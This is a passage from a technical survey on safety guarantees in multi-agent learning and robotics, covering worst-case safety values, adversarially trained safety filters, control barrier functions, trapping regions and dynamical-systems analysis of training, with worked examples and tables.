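The attacker's best strategy is to go left with probability 1/3, which gives a 1/3 chance of scoring against either defence. With two attempts available, a block on the first is worth 1/3 instead of 0, because the attacker can try again. Solving the matrix with this change shows that the attacker should go left on the first attempt with probability 1/5, which raises the overall chance of scoring to 7/15.

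Suppose a trained attacker goes left a third of the time on both attempts. A defender who always covers the left on the first attempt holds the attacker to 4/9, which is 1/45, or about 0.02, less than it would get at equilibrium. A trained opponent could easily miss such a small weakness, but the exact calculation shows it.

General-sum games may have several equilibria, and PRISM-games looks for one with the highest total payoff. If the game has no time limit, PRISM-games repeats the calculation until the values hardly change, so the answer is accurate only to a chosen tolerance. The number of joint states limits the method, since two robots on a 10-by-10 grid have 10,000 joint positions and four have 100 million. The result also applies only to the finite model, which approximates the real robots.

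### Safety against any opponent

An agent that must never crash needs a guarantee that does not depend on the opponent's incentives. With $h$ defined as before, the worst-case safety value is

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The agent's own policy $\pi_1$ maximizes the smallest future value of $h$, and the opponent's policy $\pi_2$ minimizes it. If $V(x) \ge 0$, the agent has a policy that keeps it safe from $x$ against every permitted opponent. Splitting the present from the future gives the discrete-time form of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

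$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ h(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{d} V\big(f(x, u, d)\big) \Big\},$$

where $u$ is the agent's action and $d$ the opponent's. Because the minimum over $d$ comes inside the maximum over $u$, the opponent responds as if it had already seen $u$. This is a cautious assumption when both really act at the same time.

One car follows another, both at 10 m/s. The follower can brake at 5 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s². If both brake fully, the follower needs 10 m to stop and the leader 6.25 m, so the worst-case value is the current gap minus 3.75 m. At a gap of 3 m the follower is unsafe, even though it would never crash behind a leader that keeps its speed.

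If the leader can brake at 10 m/s², the required gap rises to 5 m. "Any opponent" therefore means any opponent within limits the designer has chosen. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that this holds even when a learning algorithm finds the opponent's policy, because the designer still decides what that policy may do.

Few systems have a formula as simple as the car's. The standard numerical method stores $V$ on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a small race car with five variables, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, needed about 91 million values, or 0.7 GB, and they put the practical limit at six variables. Two such cars have ten variables, so at the same resolution their joint grid would have about 8 quadrillion values and take up about 66 million GB.

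### Training an adversary

ISAACS replaces the grid with three neural networks. One controls the car, another chooses disturbances to make it fail, and a critic estimates the worst-case safety value. The critic and the adversary update more often than the controller, so that the adversary has time to find a strong response. The algorithm also keeps a leaderboard of earlier controllers and adversaries. In each episode, the controller faces an adversary drawn from the leaderboard, and more successful adversaries are drawn more often. Drawing from the leaderboard stops the controller from adapting to a single opponent.

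Guarantees for this kind of training are limited. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) proves that a form of policy iteration converges to the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe, and reports no safety violations against learned adversaries on classic control tasks. For neural networks, *MAGICS* (2024) proves only local convergence, to a point where neither the controller nor the adversary can improve through small changes, so a very different attack might still succeed.

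Hsu and colleagues could measure how often this happens because five variables are few enough to compute the true worst case on a grid. The trained controller failed from 10.4% of the states that the best controller could keep safe. In simulations against the learned adversary, the trained controller survived from 12% of the states where it fails under the true worst case, so a test against that adversary alone would have wrongly passed those states.

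In such a simulation, a weak controller makes the test too strict, because the agent fails where one with a better controller would survive, while a weak adversary makes the test too lenient. Hsu and colleagues therefore built a safety filter that keeps the learned controller but not the learned adversary.

1. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step and the learned controller for the following steps, without any disturbance.
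2. It adds a simple feedback rule that steers the car back towards this path.
3. Around each point of the path, it computes a region that contains every position to which the permitted disturbances could push the car.
4. It allows the proposed action only if none of these regions touches an obstacle or the edge of the road.

The table compares this filter with two simpler ones, tested from 395 starting states against the true worst-case disturbance.

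| How the filter judges an action | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Sign of the critic's safety value | 94% |
| Simulated game against the learned adversary | 99% |
| All permitted disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

The theorem behind the last row guarantees safety only for the simulated steps and one more. A permanent guarantee also requires the regions to end inside a set that some known controller can keep invariant. The theorem also requires a bound on the error from linearizing the car's motion, but the experiment used a 5% allowance on the disturbances instead.

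### Larger robots and stronger tests

A direct successor applies adversarial training to a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, far beyond the reach of any grid. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove that the exact worst-case safety value is itself a barrier function. Their filter changes the proposed action as little as possible subject to

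$$\min_{d}\ Q(x, u, d) \ge \beta(V(x)), \qquad \beta(r) \le r.$$

Here $Q(x,u,d)$ is the worst-case safety value when the next actions are $u$ and $d$, and $\beta$ sets how much of the safety margin one step may use. A trained adversary network supplies the minimizing $d$, so the filter needs no equations for the robot's motion.

The adversary could push the robot's body with a force of up to 50 N, and a run failed if the body came within 10 cm of the ground. In 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% of runs with this filter, in 38% with a filter that switched to a backup controller at the last moment, and in 16% without a filter. If the trials are independent, the 100% result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. The filter also predicts the next push using the same adversary that attacked the robot in the trials, so the test does not show how well it works against attacks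 that this adversary never learned.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the exact theory does not apply to the neural approximation, and suggest statistical calibration or simulation checks afterwards. Their theorem on the approximate filter covers only adversaries similar to the trained one.

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) measures safety by the smallest total disturbance that would cause a failure. For a car driving away from an obstacle, this disturbance is large because it would first have to turn the car around. In theory, the resulting filter guarantees safety as long as the opponent's total disturbance stays within a budget, but neural networks only approximate the exact value of the smallest disturbance. Its tests include a robot in an adversarial crowd and several agents that swap positions with delayed tracking. It balanced safety and task performance better than the filters it was compared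 with.

### Sets that learning cannot leave

Opponents may also continue to learn after deployment. Since gradient learning can circle or leave an equilibrium, a designer may seek only a guarantee that the policies stay within acceptable limits. Let $x$ contain the policy parameters of all agents, and let one update be $x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma F(x_t)$ with step size $\gamma$. *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2023) defines a trapping region as a closed and bounded set $T$ such that every update from a point in $T$ ends in the interior of $T$. Learning that starts in $T$ therefore never leaves it, so $T$ is a forward invariant set in the space of policies. If $T$ is convex, it also contains at least one point that the update leaves unchanged, though this point may repel nearby policies and need not be a Nash equilibrium.

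If $T$ is a box and the steps are small enough, it suffices to check its sides. On each side, the parameter that is at its limit must move back inwards. One of their examples has two competing companies that choose how much to produce. With the numbers they use, the companies' gradients are

$$F_1 = 0.5 - 2x_1 - 0.2x_2, \qquad F_2 = 0.5 - 2x_2 - 0.1x_1.$$

The candidate box has $x_1$ between 0.15 and 0.3 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Company 1 raises its output on the side $x_1 = 0.15$, because $F_1$ is at least 0.14 there, and lowers its output on the side $x_1 = 0.3$, because $F_1$ is at most $-0.12$ there. The two sides for company 2 pass the same check. With steps below 0.0025, neither company ever learns to stop producing.

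For more complicated dynamics, the algorithm needs a bound $L$ on how fast $F$ can change. It evaluates $F$ at the centre of a side. If the result points outwards, the box is not a trapping region. If it points inwards by more than $L$ times half the side's diameter, the whole side passes. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the side in half and checks both pieces. The printed formula for the running time counts the halvings in each direction rather than the resulting pieces, so it underestimates the time.

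Another example adds a weak restoring force to the circling game. The costs are $x^4 + \varepsilon xy$ and $y^4 - \varepsilon xy$, a simplified model of one network that produces fakes and another that tries to detect them. Czechowski and Oliehoek report that the box from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ is a trapping region for $\varepsilon$ up to $0.04$. At exactly $0.04$, however, the update at one corner of each side is zero, so the box is not a trapping region. The largest step size they give for this case is $10^{-17}$, which looks like a rounding error.

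They also write that a Lyapunov function is impossible in this game because learning ends in a cycle. The cycle does rule out a proof of convergence to the equilibrium, but a Lyapunov function can still prove practical stability. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and a step of 0.0017, the cycle has a radius of only about 0.0005, and $x^2 + y^2$ decreases everywhere outside a similarly small disc. The box gives a much looser bound.

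### Traffic lights that keep learning

If the learning dynamics are available only through a simulator, the designer can sample points on each side of the box. Czechowski and Oliehoek did this for four neighbouring road crossings, each learning to divide a 60-second cycle between two directions. The safety requirement was at least 20 seconds of green for each direction. They tested 125 points on each of the box's eight sides, and the learning dynamics pointed inwards at all 1,000. The check took half an hour on 32 processors, while simulating 500 learning steps took about eight hours.

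This result is evidence but not proof, because the test points were 5 seconds of green time apart and the update could point outwards between them, for example where a queue starts to block the next crossing. A theorem shows that the sampled check is sufficient for a proof if $L$ is small enough, but nobody has a value of $L$ for the traffic simulator.

A designer who controls all the lights could get the same guarantee by clipping each green time to between 20 and 40 seconds. The check is more useful when the agents have different owners. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could approve the learning algorithms of automated vehicles before the vehicles go on the road. The approval would lapse if an owner changed the algorithm. Noise in the updates could also push the policies out of the region, even if the policies move inwards on average.

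The number of parameters is a tighter restriction. With five points in each direction, a box with 20 parameters needs about 19 trillion points on each side, so the method cannot handle whole neural networks. It may work if training continues for only a few weights.

### Measuring how the policies move

For larger learners, researchers can record the policies during training and analyse their motion. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat each agent's update as one part of a coupled, noisy dynamical system:

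$$\theta^i_{k+1} = g^i(\theta^1_k, \theta^2_k) + \nu_k.$$

Here $\theta^i$ contains agent $i$'s parameters, and $\nu$ combines the noise from exploration, the environment and random training samples. Many earlier studies average this noise away by modelling an infinite population of learners.

The experiments covered four two-player games and a task in which three agents spread out over landmarks. The algorithms were tabular Q-learning, policy gradient and independent deep Q-networks, in which each agent trains its own network to predict the value of its actions. The table gives two of the measures for the deep networks, averaged over eight training runs. The Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which two almost identical training states move apart. The correlation dimension describes the shape the policies trace out and is 0 for a point and 1 for a closed loop.

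| Game | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Stag Hunt | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Spreading out (three agents) | about 0 | 0.44 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the policies mostly settled near mutual defection, while in Matching Pennies they kept cycling. Plots of when the parameters return to earlier values support this reading.

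The numbers are harder to interpret on their own. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret a dimension of 0.44 as a fixed point in the Prisoner's Dilemma but as a noisy cycle in the three-agent task. By their own criteria, the positive exponent in Matching Pennies would indicate chaos, but they describe the motion as cyclical. They acknowledge that the estimates depend on how much early training they discard and how they project high-dimensional parameters. The measures help compare training runs, but they do not guarantee where learning will go next.

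The study also shows that the dynamics are sensitive to settings that engineers often choose by habit. In Matching Pennies, a discount factor close to 1 suppressed the cycling. Reducing random exploration to zero made learning converge to a fixed point, while a small amount of exploration produced cycles. The fixed point without exploration would be a poor result, because an agent that never explores always picks the action it rates highest, and an opponent that knows this action wins every round. Training would have settled at a joint policy with an exploitability of 2.

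### A crossing where no joint policy passes every check

The game of Chicken shows how the checks can give different results. Two cars meet at a crossing, and each either drives on or yields. In Rudd-Jones and colleagues' version, each gets 2 if both yield. If only one drives on, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both drive on, they crash and each gets $-1$.

| Joint policy | Exploitability | Safe whatever the other car does? | Does gradient learning stay nearby? |
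|---|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | 4 | Yes, for both cars | No |
| Each drives on with probability 2/3 | 0 | No, for neither car | No |
| Car 1 drives on, car 2 yields | 0 | Only for car 2 | Yes |

In the second row, neither car can gain by changing its policy, because driving on and yielding both earn 2/3 on average. Yet the cars crash in 4/9 of rounds, so a policy with zero exploitability can still violate a state constraint often. In the third row, learning has settled and there are no crashes, but car 1 is safe only as long as car 2 keeps yielding.

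An agent can follow every safety rule and still fail at its task. Wu and colleagues saw this when their robots defended a line against a human attacker. One defender, trained with constrained policy optimization (the single-agent method that MACPO extends), broke no safety rule in ten trials but never stopped the attacker, because it only wandered across the field. The S2C defender held the line in seven of ten trials and broke a safety rule in one. Even with no violations in ten trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%.
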